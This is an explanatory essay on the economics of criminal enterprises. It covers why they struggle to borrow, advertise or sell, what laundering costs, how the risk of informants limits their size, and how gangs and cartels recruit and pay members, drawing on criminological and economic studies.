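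A deposit is much less useful when one side has to trust the other with more money than the deposit covers. A launderer who has put up $100,000 and receives $1 million can gain by disappearing, unless future business is worth more than the difference. A larger deposit would help, but it would tie up more of the launderer's money. A market also cannot easily hold the payment for a promise that takes five years to keep, or judge whether a partner has done a fair share of the work. A court can order people to hand over property that they never put up as a deposit, and the court will usually still exist when a dispute arises.

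The guarantee markets also relied on lawful companies. Telegram and Tether were chokepoints, meaning suppliers that an operation needs and that can refuse to serve it. Telegram's ban did little lasting damage to the trade because merchants could open new channels or move to another market. Freezing money was harder to get around. When Tether froze Xinbi's wallets, the operators complained to their users about "arbitrary freezing", but to recover a deposit caught in the seizure, a vendor would have had to explain its purpose to an American court.

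## Why can criminals not borrow, advertise or sell the business?

Criminals struggle to borrow because a loan is a promise to pay later, and their substitutes for a court are bad at enforcing such promises. Escrow does not help, because a borrower cannot spend money that a third party is holding. Lawful firms use loans and investors to grow, advertise under names that customers recognise, and sell the whole business when the owner retires. Reuter argues in the National Institute of Justice essay that illegal firms can do very little of this. He calls the shortage of external capital "possibly the most significant influence" on how illegal markets are organised.

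### What a lender needs to know

In the eighteenth century, lending to a firm usually meant lending to its owner. By the end of the nineteenth, companies had identities of their own, and outsiders no longer took one person's retirement as a sign that the business had changed. People could then lend to a company without helping to run it, because auditors checked its books for them.

An illegal business keeps as few books as possible because the police can use them as evidence, and no reputable auditor will vouch for the books it does keep. Reuter considers whether some people might specialise in auditing criminals. Such an auditor would know the affairs of many businesses, so the auditor's arrest could endanger all of them. Auditors also depend on being well known, and the police would probably hear of them too.

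Criminals also have trouble offering collateral. A bank that lends an airline the money for a plane can claim the plane if the airline stops paying, and the airline can fly it in the meantime. Someone who lends a smuggler the money for a boat can't go to court to claim the boat, and the smuggler has good reason to hide it. The lender could keep the boat until the smuggler repaid the loan, but then the smuggler couldn't use it. Keeping watch over the boat while the smuggler used it would involve the lender in the smuggling.

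Repayment also depends on the borrower staying alive and free. If the borrower dies or goes to prison, the successor can deny knowing about the debt, and the lender may not know who the successor is.

Charging more interest does not solve this, because it drives away the safest borrowers. Suppose half of all bookmakers are careful and have a 5 per cent chance of arrest in a year, while the other half are careless and have a 35 per cent chance. Anyone arrested repays nothing. A lender who could tell them apart would break even by charging the careful ones about 5 per cent interest, but careful bookmakers cannot prove they are careful. If the lender lends to everyone, a fifth of the loans go bad and it must charge 25 per cent to break even. A careful bookmaker who can earn 15 per cent on extra money will not borrow at that rate. Once the careful ones drop out, the lender must charge about 54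 per cent, and only people who take big risks for big profits will still want the money. Economists call this adverse selection, and Reuter thinks it may leave only the riskiest borrowers in the market.

Investors who take a share of the profits depend even more on honest accounts, because the manager can declare a low profit. Partners who work in the business can make spot checks, but these take time. One partner in a bookmaking business, for example, might note what a few customers bet that day and compare it with the other partner's figures. *Optimal Law Enforcement and Criminal Organization* (Garoupa, 1999) models a criminal boss who charges others a fixed sum at the start to work under a kind of franchise, so the boss doesn't need to check their profits. But a newcomer has to raise that sum, which is hard when nobody will lend it.

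### How much slower is growth without loans?

Suppose a lawful firm has $1 million of its own and borrows $2 million at 6 per cent. It earns 15 per cent on the $3 million, or $450,000. After paying $120,000 in interest, it keeps $330,000, a 33 per cent return on its own money. An illegal firm with $1 million and no loans would make $150,000 at the same 15 per cent, and would have to earn 33 per cent to match the lawful firm's return.

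If both firms reinvest all their profits, and the bank keeps lending the lawful firm $2 for every $1 of its own, the lawful firm's own money grows twentyfold in about ten and a half years. The illegal firm needs more than 21 years, and its owner may well be in prison before then. But borrowing only helps a firm that earns more than the interest rate. If both firms earned 4 per cent, the lawful one would pay its entire profit to the bank.

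Reuter makes an exception for heroin importers, who could grow without borrowing. A kilogram of pure heroin cost more than twice as much in the United States as it did when it left Europe, so one successful deal could double an importer's capital. Five in a row would turn $50,000 into $1.6 million. With a 10 per cent chance of losing everything on each deal, an importer would have a 59 per cent chance of completing all five.

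A numbers bank grows much more slowly. It needs a large cash reserve because many customers bet on the same favourite numbers and because collectors are slow to pay what they owe. Reuter puts the reserve at perhaps six months of gross earnings. For the average New York bank, with a gross profit of about $100,000 a year, that would be $50,000. Doubling the business would take another $50,000, nearly all the owner kept in a year before living expenses.

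The lack of loans therefore explains why numbers banks stay small better than it explains why heroin businesses do. An importer who can double their money in one deal and still stays small must have some other reason, such as fear of informants.

### The credit that criminals do get

Drug dealers often get goods on credit through "fronting", in which a supplier hands over drugs and the dealer pays after selling them. Moeller and Sandberg studied the practice in *Credit and Trust* by interviewing 68 imprisoned dealers in Norway, most of them in the middle of the distribution chain. Fronting can have the same effect as a bank loan. Suppose a dealer buys $10,000 worth of drugs with cash and another $20,000 worth on credit, then sells everything at a 20 per cent mark-up. The profit is $6,000. Even if the supplier charges $1,000 extra for the credit, the dealer makes $5,000, a 50 per cent return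 on the original $10,000.

The supplier can lend without audited books because the loan is short and the dealer wants the next delivery. If the dealer cannot pay, the supplier may do better to front more drugs and collect the debt from later sales than to write it off or use violence. But the supplier has to know the dealer, and a dealer cannot pay wages or rent a warehouse with amphetamine taken on credit. The credit can make one dealer's business larger, but it brings no new money into the trade because the supplier is in the trade too.

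Some illegal businesses also have investors. Huione, a conglomerate, had a 30 per cent stake in Tudou, the kind of arrangement Reuter thought very difficult, but few illegal businesses have such an investor. Criminals who control a legal company may be able to borrow in its name.

Cryptocurrency could make better collateral than a boat. A lender can hold the coins until the borrower repays, check their price at any moment and sell them without going to court. But as with the boat, the borrower can't use the collateral until the loan is repaid. And since coins can lose value quickly, the lender will want coins worth more than the loan. A borrower might have to lock up $150,000 in coins to get $100,000, when they could have spent the $150,000 on the business. Such a loan is useful to somebody who wants to keep the coins in the hope that their price will rise, but it does little for a business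 that is short of capital.

### Advertising to the police

A lawful firm spends money on its name because customers who like the product will look for the name again. A drug dealer who does the same also helps the police work out which sales come from the same business. Rivals can put the name on worse goods, and the dealer cannot sue them. Reuter found a few exceptions. Some numbers banks in Chicago printed the names of rock groups on their betting slips, and some heroin sellers in New York reportedly used brand names for a time.

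Advertising online is cheap, but the police can read it too. The GAO, which investigates for the US Congress, describes a 2023 indictment of Hanhong Medicine Technology, a company in Wuhan. The indictment alleges that Hanhong openly advertised fentanyl ingredients on websites and social media, sold them to a manufacturer in Mexico, and shipped more than 43 kilograms to undercover federal agents in Florida. The charges are unproven, and in December 2025 the case was on hold because the defendants were fugitives. If the allegations are true, the advertisements did reach the police, as Reuter would expect, but they also brought in real customers, and the sellers remained at large.

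Ransomware groups also use brand names, but often give them up quickly. According to Europol, Akira, which appeared in 2023, has links to members of Conti, a prominent group that ceased to exist in 2022. Many of the most threatening brands belong to experienced attackers who have worked together for years. They keep their skills and contacts when they change names, so they lose less by dropping a brand than a brewer would. A new name presumably also makes them harder to follow, since investigators have traditionally treated each brand as a separate network.

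### Why the business is hard to sell

The buyer of a lawful company gets its equipment, name and customer relationships, and legal title to what the company owns. In an illegal business, the equipment usually accounts for little of the profit, and customers tend to follow the person who serves them. The staff may also try to take over by force if they don't fear or trust the new owner as they did the old one. Only a few people have the right reputation to buy such a business safely. Reuter thinks this explains why owners often pass the business on within the family.

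An owner who can't sell has less reason to invest, even years before retiring. Suppose spending $100,000 on winning customers would bring in $20,000 a year. An owner who plans to retire in three years would get back only $60,000. If the business were legal, a buyer might pay for the income from later years. The illegal owner does better to keep the $100,000 or put it into legal property that their children can inherit. Growth also tends to start late, because a founder who can't borrow may have to save for years before opening.

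Some illegal businesses outlast their leaders. Europol finds that the networks on its list replace arrested members easily, and that some leaders keep giving orders from prison. The GAO describes, for example, Jorge Damian Roman-Figueroa, who received an eight-year sentence in Mexico and, according to US prosecutors, still runs a people-smuggling operation. Reuter mentions the Herrera family, Mexican heroin importers who were said to have survived the loss of many leaders and expanded into other trades. These cases weaken the claim that an illegal firm ends with its owner, but they give less reason to think an owner could sell the firm to a stranger, because Europol attributes the networks' cohesion largely to family ties and old friendships.

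### What laundering costs

Owners who want to buy legal property with illegal profits usually have to disguise where the money came from, and launderers' fees for this vary widely. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* describes launderers in the United States who kept about 20 per cent of the money that Nigerian criminals extorted from boys and young men over nude images, before an intermediary in Nigeria took a further cut. A man in Maryland who handled money from romance and investment frauds usually charged 20 per cent or more. According to the news site ForkLog, some services buy stolen cryptocurrency at a discount instead of charging a fee.

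Laundering drug cash has become cheaper. Current and former US drug enforcement agents quoted in California Insider's *China Became World's Largest Money Launderer* say the usual fee was 10 to 15 per cent before Chinese networks took over the market in 2015 and 2016. Those networks charged almost nothing for several years, and have since charged between zero and 6 per cent. These figures are the agents' estimates, but officials also told the GAO that Chinese networks charge less than the Colombian launderers who once dominated the trade in New York.

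The low fees depend on China's limits on how much foreign currency its citizens can buy. A launderer collects a cartel's dollars in the United States, and an associate in Mexico immediately pays the cartel in pesos, minus a commission. The launderer then sells the dollars at a high price to a Chinese customer who wants to buy, for example, a house in America. The customer transfers yuan from one Chinese bank account to another, so none of this money has to cross a border. Because the customer pays so much for the dollars, the launderer can afford to charge the cartel very little.

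The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) cites a Treasury finding that some laundering networks still pay the cartel if thieves or the police take the cash. Drug traffickers can therefore buy something close to insurance, although no court would enforce it.

A laundering fee can take a large part of the profit because launderers charge it on the whole sum they handle. Suppose an illegal firm spends $100,000, takes in $133,000 and launders all of it. A 20 per cent fee leaves $106,400, cutting the return from 33 per cent to about 6 per cent. A 6 per cent fee leaves about $125,000, a return of 25 per cent, and so takes roughly as much as a 25 per cent tax on profits would. In practice the firm loses less than this, because it can pay many of its workers and suppliers with unlaundered cash.

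The sums that the largest traffickers launder also suggest that they are not short of capital. In one case described by the GAO, US prosecutors say that more than $50 million in drug money passed between members of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel and Chinese underground money exchanges. Some drug money goes back into the business, for instance to buy chemicals. But a trafficker with millions to launder could probably finance a larger operation without a loan, so Reuter's judgement about capital fits small gambling businesses better than it fits the cartels.

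## How does the risk of informants limit size?

Heroin importers can grow without loans, so something else must keep their businesses small, and Reuter's other main explanation is the risk of informants. If each of n insiders has the same chance p of exposing the business in a year, and each acts independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2 per cent, this comes to 18 per cent for a group of 10, 64 per cent for a group of 50 and 98 per cent for a group of 200. On average, the group of 10 would last about five years, the group of 50 about one year and the group of 200 about three months.

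Growth can still pay. If each member brings in a profit of $50,000 a year, a group of 10 makes $2.5 million over five years, and a group of 50 makes the same amount in one year. A boss who dreads prison will prefer the smaller group, because arrest comes four years later. But the larger group may be the better choice if each member earns more in a big operation. The formula therefore describes a disadvantage of growing, which the boss has to weigh against any economies of scale, and does not set a maximum size.

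### How often do people talk?

The result depends heavily on p, which is hard to measure. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three American government secrets to test whether conspiracy theories such as a faked moon landing were plausible. The secrets were the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. For each secret, Grimes used the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure to calculate the lowest p that would give at least a 50% chance of exposure by then.

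The surveillance programme, with up to 30,000 people over six years, gave a yearly chance of about 4 in a million that any one person would expose the secret. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gave almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave about 1 in 4,000. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5 per cent chance of exposure. At the FBI rate, the limit would be about 42 people. At 2 per cent a year, even one person would exceed the 5 per cent risk over five years.

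Grimes acknowledges that these estimates could be wrong in either direction. All three secrets came out, and leaving out secrets that stayed hidden makes people look more likely to talk than they are. But the estimates also count whole workforces as insiders. If only 300 of the 30,000 people at the National Security Agency knew about the surveillance, the true p was about 100 times higher. The formula also wrongly caps the rate of leaks at one a year, so even a million conspirators would have a 37 per cent chance of going a year without a leak. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equation for groups whose size changes but kept this cap.

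More importantly, these cases differ from a criminal business. Superiors ignored the hundreds of letters that the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote to them about the laboratory's methods, so an insider can talk for years without exposing anything. The officials who kept quiet also weren't facing prison sentences they could shorten by informing, whereas an arrested drug courier may be facing ten years. Grimes's rates are therefore a poor guide to how likely drug dealers are to inform, and the 2 per cent used above is only an illustration.

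Insiders may not act independently either. If 50 relatives always talked or kept silent together, the chance of exposure would be 2 per cent, not 64, and copies of one AI system might come close to behaving this way. Among ordinary accomplices, their influence on one another is more likely to raise the risk. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2013), in *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime*, note that members of a larger group are more willing to talk because they fear that someone else will talk first. If this raised p from 2 to 3 per cent as a group grew from 10 people to 50, the chance of exposure would reach 78 per cent.

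### What each defence costs

The police usually rank the people in an illegal trade by importance. According to the National Institute of Justice essay, a minor figure can generally stay free by informing on a more important one, but the head of the business has nobody more important to offer. Employees are the greatest threat because they know about future deals as well as past ones, so if one informs, the police can be waiting when the goods arrive.

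One defence is to divide the staff into cells that know little about each other. A heroin wholesaler might use agents to recruit the people who dilute the drug, so that these workers never learn the wholesaler's name. Staff who have to know more might go to a café every Thursday and receive instructions for a deal that evening, which leaves them little time to tell anyone. If 50 people work as one group and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of exposing everybody, the business loses an average of 32 people a year. If they work in ten cells of five, and informants can expose only their own cell, it loses about five. But ten small cells need more supervision than one large group. The boss also wants to deal with as few managers as possible, which limits the number of cells.

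High pay gives employees more to lose if the boss goes to prison, especially if they have agreed to work for nobody else. Threats against informants also cost money, because the boss has to hire enforcers and loyal employees want extra pay for the risk that the enforcers will mistake them for informants.

Employees also want extra pay for the risk they pose to each other, and the total can grow much faster than the workforce. Suppose each worker wants an extra $500 a year for every colleague who could inform on them. Ten workers have nine colleagues each, so together they want $45,000. Fifty workers want $1,225,000, about 27 times as much. Reuter points out that this gives the employer another reason to split up the staff.

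The boss can also rely on relatives, who are loyal but few. Cells ease this shortage because the boss needs to trust only the people who could identify the boss, and a small family may be enough to fill those roles.

Customers know less than the staff, but there are more of them, they have little loyalty, and most investigations start with them. A loan shark may frighten a borrower by saying the money belongs to "Fat Tony", but the borrower can then give that name to the police.

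### Who should know whom?

Secrecy makes it harder for members of a group to control each other. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models this problem. Members can confide something damaging in a colleague, such as where they live. Like the smugglers' photographs, this makes their promises more believable, but if the police catch the colleague, they also catch the members who confided.

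In one example, a group of four gains 1 for each member who has confided in somebody and loses 2 for each member the police catch. The police have a 25 per cent chance of catching A directly, and the same chance of catching B. Confiding in B hurts A only if the police catch B and would not have caught A anyway. The chance of that is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19 per cent, so A's confiding loses the group 0.375 on average. That is less than the gain of 1, so A and B should confide in each other.

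C and D are at least as easy to catch as A and B. They can either confide in each other or join A and B by confiding in one of them. If the police have a 30 per cent chance of catching each of C and D, the loss per person is 0.42 if they confide in each other and 0.61 if they join A and B, so the group should split into two pairs. At 60 per cent the losses are 0.48 and 0.35, so C and D should join A and B. Joining becomes the better choice at about 44 per cent. People whom the police will probably catch anyway lose little by confiding in somebody safer, and are dangerous to confide in.

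Larger groups follow the same pattern. If the police are about equally likely to catch everyone, members should form separate pairs or confide in nobody. If the risks differ greatly, the members in most danger should confide in the one or two who are safest, which creates a hierarchy. When watching everybody equally would lead the group to form pairs, the police do better to leave one member alone, because the group then reorganises around that person and works less well.

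The best structure also depends on whether the police watch people or look for crimes. Suppose they have a 25 per cent chance of directly catching anyone who commits crimes and no chance of directly catching anyone else. If all four members commit crimes and are organised in two pairs, the group gains 4 but loses 3.5 to arrests. If A commits no crimes and only keeps the secrets of the other three, the group gains 3 and loses 1.5, so the hierarchy does better. Baccara and Bar-Isaac think this matches the Mafia, whose leaders usually leave the crimes to others.

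The model takes the number of members as given, so it does not predict an ideal size. But in a group made up of pairs, each member is in danger from only one other person, whether the group has 4 members or 400. Such a group can grow as long as two people can do each job without telling anyone else.

### Is a cautious group safer?

Criminologists call this choice the trade-off between efficiency and security, an idea that Carlo Morselli and colleagues developed in 2007. Sharing information helps a group work quickly but makes it easier to expose. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network*, found that one network became less centralised when the police targeted it intensively. They argue that this flexibility, which researchers usually see as a strength, may make a network's eventual collapse worse under intense police pressure.

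In 2026, Manzi and Calderoni, in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, tried to measure the trade-off. They based a computer model on a drug group in Naples that grew from 44 members to 66 in two years, and ran each version 1,000 times over five simulated years. "Efficient" groups recruited more freely and traded more, while "secure" groups shared less information and had strict rules for admitting members. When the police arrested people only one at a time, about 85 per cent of the efficient groups survived, compared with fewer than half of the secure ones. Adding one large raid after two years gave these results:

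| Members arrested in the raid | Efficient groups that survived | Secure groups that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 12.4% |

Nearly all the groups that failed ran out of money, although arrests had often weakened them first. In a second set of simulations, efficient groups faced more raids, which came earlier and took more members. Secure groups then did better, except when raids were small. Manzi and Calderoni had to assume this extra police attention, and they acknowledge that without it efficient groups would almost automatically have done better. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how much secrecy handicaps a group than of how much police attention it avoids. Caution also did not keep groups small. Without large raids, both kinds of group grew from about 40 members to just over 70.

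Harsher penalties can make a group both smaller and more careful. In Garoupa's model, a boss whose recruits face longer sentences takes on fewer of them but spends more on teaching each one to avoid arrest. A boss who personally faces a longer sentence spends less on teaching, because well-taught recruits know more about the boss. Garoupa adds that a small group is easier to manage and makes fewer mistakes, so less severe enforcement could sometimes work better. If p stayed at 2 per cent, a crackdown that cut a group from 50 people to 10 would lower its yearly chance of exposure from 64 to 18 per cent. If the remaining members' extra care also halved p, the chance would fall to just under 10 per cent.

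Smaller groups do not necessarily mean less crime. Mansour, Marceau and Mongrain show in *Gangs and Crime Deterrence* that under some conditions tougher enforcement increases both the number of competing gangs and the total they sell. A gang with a market to itself can hold back supply to keep the price high. If three gangs replace it, each may sell less than the old gang while the three together sell more.

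### New cities and new products

A business that expands into new places or trades gives its informants more agencies to talk to. In 1950 only the city police were responsible for enforcing the gambling laws in New York. By 1970 the FBI, the federal tax service and a state commission could investigate too. The FBI could investigate if a business took bets across state lines or handled more than $2,000 a day, and the average numbers bank took more than twice that. If each agency had a 10 per cent chance of recruiting an informant in a year, the chance that at least one of the four would succeed would be 34 per cent.

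Bribing one agency may not be enough to protect a bookmaker. If corrupt police protect him by arresting his competitors, they have a reason to report the corruption to an honest agency. A large bookmaker is also a likely target for honest investigators and, once arrested, can offer them information about the bribes in return for leniency. Reuter therefore expects bribes to cost more as a business grows, although the police may also avoid pursuing large businesses because such businesses are harder to catch.

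A boss will have trouble finding out who has informed in a distant city, and may have nobody there to punish the informant. Some businesses accept the extra risk of a second product when their customers want both, as many marijuana importers did with cocaine. But Reuter knew of no illegal business that had spread into several unrelated trades, as legal conglomerates do.

### What happened when Italy rewarded informants?

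Italian prosecutors had little success against the Sicilian Mafia before its members began to testify. In the late 1960s, one trial of 114 defendants produced ten convictions, and another ended with the acquittal of all 64. At the Maxi Trial in Palermo, which ended in 1987, the court convicted 360 of 474 defendants. Most of the crucial evidence came from two informants, Tommaso Buscetta and Salvatore Contorno. A 1982 law that made it a crime to belong to a mafia also helped. Buscetta described a governing commission, and this central control made the leaders easier to convict because prosecutors could argue that the commission's members were responsible for crimes committed on the Mafia's behalf.

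In 1991 Italy introduced leniency and a protection programme for mafia members who informed on others. Acconcia and colleagues explain that leniency can also help bosses recruit. A recruit who faces a 20 per cent chance of a ten-year sentence loses two years on average. If informing reduces the sentence to two years, a recruit who plans to inform loses less than five months on average, and will join for lower pay. Leniency therefore reduces crime only if the added risk to bosses outweighs their savings on pay.

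Mafia murders in Italy fell from 719 in 1991 to 119 in 2007, and from about 50 to about 20 per cent as a share of other intentional murders. Acconcia and colleagues used murder data because few murders go unreported. They found no similar fall in murders in the regions with the least mafia activity, while bank robberies and kidnappings rose during the 1990s. Mafia murders followed the same pattern in four provinces with different mafia groups, so the end of a single gang war cannot explain the fall.

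They also compared prosecutions for mafia membership with prosecutions for membership in other criminal associations, whose members could not get this leniency. They calculated the ratio of prosecutions to crimes reported by the police, which could exceed 1 because informants told prosecutors about further crimes. The ratio rose to about 2 for mafias but stayed at around 1 for other groups. In the four southern regions where mafias were strongest, it rose by 0.116 a year for mafias between 1993 and 2005, compared with 0.029 for other groups.

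This is good evidence that prosecutors made progress against the mafias, but weaker evidence that leniency was the cause. The figures for individual provinces begin only after the law, and Italy increased the penalties for mafia members at the same time. In 1992 the Mafia murdered Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, the two judges behind the Maxi Trial, and the state responded with much harsher prison conditions for bosses. Mafias may also have learned to do business with fewer murders. Acconcia and colleagues did not measure membership, so their results cannot show whether the mafias shrank.

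### Racketeers and price-fixers

American prosecutors have relied on informants in a similar way, helped by a 1970 racketeering law that lets them charge a boss with running a criminal enterprise. Buscetta also testified in New York's "Pizza Connection" trial in the mid-1980s. In 1992 Salvatore Gravano, the second-in-command of New York's Gambino family, testified against its boss, John Gotti, who received a life sentence. Gravano admitted to 19 murders and received five years. These cases show how much one informant can prove, but not how much crime is prevented by offering informants leniency.

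Companies that secretly agree to fix prices face a similar offer. Since 1993, the first member of a cartel in the United States to confess before an investigation begins has automatically escaped criminal charges. Researchers cannot count the cartels that stay hidden, so a fall in discoveries could mean either that leniency deters cartels or that it fails to expose them.

The timing of discoveries helps to distinguish whether leniency exposes existing cartels or deters new ones. Suppose there are 100 cartels, with 10 forming and 10 discovered each year. If leniency doubles the chance of discovery, the authorities find 20 in the first year. Discoveries eventually return to 10 a year if companies keep forming 10, because the authorities cannot go on finding more cartels than companies form. If leniency also cuts the number of new cartels to 5 a year, discoveries eventually fall to 5. Nathan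 Miller (2009) found that American discoveries jumped after the 1993 change and then fell below their earlier level, which suggests that leniency both exposed cartels and deterred new ones.

### Why some large groups survive their informants

More than a thousand mafia members have cooperated with Italian prosecutors since 1991, according to Acconcia and colleagues, yet the mafias still exist. The exposure formula's assumption that one informant is enough to end the business is clearly wrong for them.

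The risk from informants depends largely on how many people each one can expose. If 2 per cent of a 1,000-member organisation inform each year and each brings down five people, the organisation loses 100 members. A group of 100 would lose 10. The larger organisation is no worse off, because both lose a tenth of their members, and either can carry on if it recruits quickly enough. Size is more dangerous when a single insider can expose everyone, as a leak of internal messages nearly did to the ransomware group Conti in 2022. But companies that break the law can grow large even though any employee might become a whistleblower.

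Family ties may explain why some organisations have fewer informants. At the end of 2008 the Italian protection programme included 833 former accomplices, and only 95 came from the 'Ndrangheta, which recruits among blood relatives. The Sicilian Mafia and the Camorra of Naples each accounted for about a third. Estimating p from these numbers would also require knowing how many members each organisation had. Some bosses, including Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, refused to talk even while serving several life sentences.

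Members rarely offered to cooperate before they were under investigation. An insider's chance of informing therefore depends largely on the chance of arrest, so an organisation that can bribe its way out of investigations can have many more insiders at the same risk.

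## Who works for criminal enterprises, and what are they paid?

An illegal business must hire carefully because any new worker could become an informant, but it cannot advertise jobs openly or ask previous employers for references. Workers take a risk too, because they cannot sue for unpaid wages.

### Checking a recruit

*The Storm Before the Calm* (Long, 2016) points out that a recruit may be an undercover police officer, a future informant or a rival's spy. To reduce these risks, criminal organisations tend to hire from families, ethnic groups or neighbourhoods they already know. They usually know the recruit's relatives too, which makes their threats more believable.

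Hiring from a small pool can make growth expensive. Suppose 20 people in a neighbourhood will work for $500 a week, but a 21st wants $520. If everyone expects the same pay, the boss also has to pay the first 20 an extra $20 each, so hiring the 21st adds $920 a week to the wage bill. A lawful firm in a small town has the same problem, but it can advertise in the next town.

Strangers need another way to show that they are genuine. A prison record can serve as a reference, because former cellmates can confirm it and few police officers would spend years in prison to support a cover story. An employer can also ask the recruit to commit a crime first, since police forces generally do not let undercover officers commit serious ones. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is much harder for an impostor to give than for a genuine candidate. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants are undercover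 officers and the rest are real criminals. If 90 per cent of the criminals pass the test but only 10 per cent of the officers do, officers make up about 0.6 per cent of those who pass.

Such tests are much worse at identifying people who will inform later. Someone who has been to prison may face a longer sentence next time, and so gain more from leniency. The police also already have that person's fingerprints. But a crime committed as a test gives the employer something to threaten the recruit with, like the smugglers' photographs.

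### What pay has to cover

In Long's model, people join a criminal organisation if its wage, minus the expected punishment and their distaste for crime, is higher than what they could earn legally. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $25,000 a year and a smuggler offers a job with a 10 per cent yearly chance of a two-year sentence. Prison would cost the worker $50,000 in lost wages. If the worker would also pay $100,000 to avoid the experience of prison, the expected punishment is 10 per cent of $150,000, or $15,000 a year. The smuggler has to offer at least $40,000 a year, and more if the worker dislikes crime or risks being shot.

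By this reasoning, people who sell drugs on a dangerous street corner should earn much more than people in similar legal jobs. *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (Levitt and Venkatesh, 2000) provides the best-known evidence on their pay. It uses four years of monthly accounts that the leader of a Chicago crack cocaine gang kept to manage the business. Few illegal businesses keep such detailed books, so this one may not be typical.

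Members of the gang earned somewhat more on average than they could have in legal work, but most of the money went to the top. The local leader made about $50,000 to $130,000 a year. The "foot soldiers" who sold on the street earned roughly the minimum wage or less, and many also had legal jobs. The pay of the leader's three officers was much closer to the sellers' than to the leader's.

About 7 per cent of the active members died violently each year. At that rate, a member who stayed four years had a 25 per cent chance of being killed, and could expect about six arrests. Levitt and Venkatesh judged that these risks far outweighed the small advantage in average pay.

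Levitt and Venkatesh explain the low pay partly by sellers' willingness to accept it for a chance at one of the few good jobs. Suppose 50 sellers earn $2,000 a year each for part-time work, and one of them will become leader in four years, then earn $100,000 a year for another four. If all have the same chance, the prospect is worth 2 per cent of $400,000, or $8,000. Spread over the four years of waiting, that adds $2,000 a year and doubles a seller's pay. Even doubled, the pay is very little for a 25 per cent chance of dying during those four years. Sellers who wrongly think they have a 10 per cent chance of becoming leader would value the prospect at $10,000 a year. Levitt and Venkatesh conclude that future riches were the main economic motive, but that economic motives alone probably cannot explain why people joined.

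A gang can afford a larger staff if people will work for lower wages in the hope of promotion. That hope is reasonable only if the gang is likely to last for years and fills its top jobs from its lower ranks. A boss who plans to leave the business to a son has less to offer an ambitious seller.

### How many recruits do Mexico's cartels need?

Mexican cartels lose thousands of members a year to killings and arrests, yet they have not disappeared. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, a study published in the journal *Science*, tried to work out how many people they must be recruiting. They modelled 150 cartels from 2012 to 2022. Each cartel recruits in proportion to its size and loses members to the state, to rival cartels and, if it is large, to internal disputes and dropouts. Leaving out this last loss, which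 is small, the change in total membership in a year is

ρC − η − V,

where C is the number of members, ρ the recruitment rate, η the number arrested and V the number killed by other cartels.

For 2021, the model estimates that the cartels recruited 19,300 people and lost 5,700 members to arrest and 6,500 to killings, so they grew by about 7,000. Total membership rose from 115,000 in 2012 to about 175,000 in 2022, with a range of 160,000 to 185,000. Counted together, the cartels would be Mexico's fifth-largest employer, though they are 150 separate groups that often kill each other's members. They lose about 7 per cent of their members a year to arrest and killings. Many legal businesses have higher staff turnover, but few of their staff leave because of death or arrest.

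With losses of 12,200 members in a year, the cartels would have needed about 235 recruits a week to keep their membership steady. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues write that the cartels would have collapsed without at least 370 a week (350 in their abstract), but 370 a week is about 19,300 a year, which is their model's estimate of actual recruitment in a year when the cartels grew.

The model also compares policies by projecting the cartels forward to 2027:

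| Policy | Cartel members in 2027, compared with 2022 | Weekly deaths in 2027, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 26% more | 40% more |
| Arrests double | 6% more | 8% more |
| Recruitment halves | 11% fewer | 25% fewer |

Doubling arrests is therefore better than changing nothing, despite the abstract's claim that more arrests lead to more murders and more members. The comparison also favours the recruitment policy because it is the larger change. In 2021, halving recruitment would have kept out about 9,650 people, while doubling arrests would have removed another 5,700. The model leaves out costs and how a government could halve recruitment.

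Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, objects that a government could do both, so neither policy is the "only way". The more serious objection is that nobody knows how many of Mexico's murder victims and prisoners belong to cartels. The model assumes that members make up 10 per cent of people killed or missing and 5 per cent of those imprisoned. Its range of 160,000 to 185,000 comes from changing the resulting totals by about a fifth in either direction, but the true figures could easily be further off.

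Even perfect figures on losses would not show how large the cartels are. If they lose 1,000 people a year and stay the same size, they must recruit 1,000, but those recruits could be replacing 1 per cent of 100,000 members or 2 per cent of 50,000. Rojas adds that the starting figure of 115,000 is a guess. The estimate of recruits is therefore a little more reliable than the estimate of members, although both depend on the assumed shares.

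The estimates for individual cartels are even less reliable. The model puts the largest, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, at 17.9 per cent of all members, or about 31,000, whereas the largest Latin American cartels on Europol's list have up to 20,000. The model starts by assuming that the second-largest cartel is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on. Its finding that ten cartels have more than half the members depends heavily on this assumption.

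Long's model is another reason to be cautious about the forecast. When legal jobs improve, a criminal organisation hires fewer people, but those who still join mind crime least. A large organisation may then demand more crime from each of them. If 100 members commit 10 crimes each and better jobs reduce them to 80 who commit 14 each, total crime rises from 1,000 to 1,120. In the model, total crime eventually falls as the organisation continues to shrink. Long does not measure how often the initial rise happens, but a policy that reduced cartel recruitment could make violence worse for a time.

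### Why skilled workers are scarce

An accountant has more to lose than a warehouse worker. Suppose the accountant earns $100,000 and faces the same 10 per cent chance of a two-year sentence. Prison would cost $200,000 in lost salary, plus the same $100,000 for the experience. A conviction would also end the accountant's career. If the only work available afterwards pays $40,000, the accountant would lose $60,000 a year, or $1.2 million over twenty years. The total loss is $1.5 million, and a 10 per cent chance of it each year amounts to an expected loss of $150,000 a year. The criminal employer therefore has to offer $250,000, which is 2.5 times the legal salary, compared with 1.6 times for the warehouse worker.

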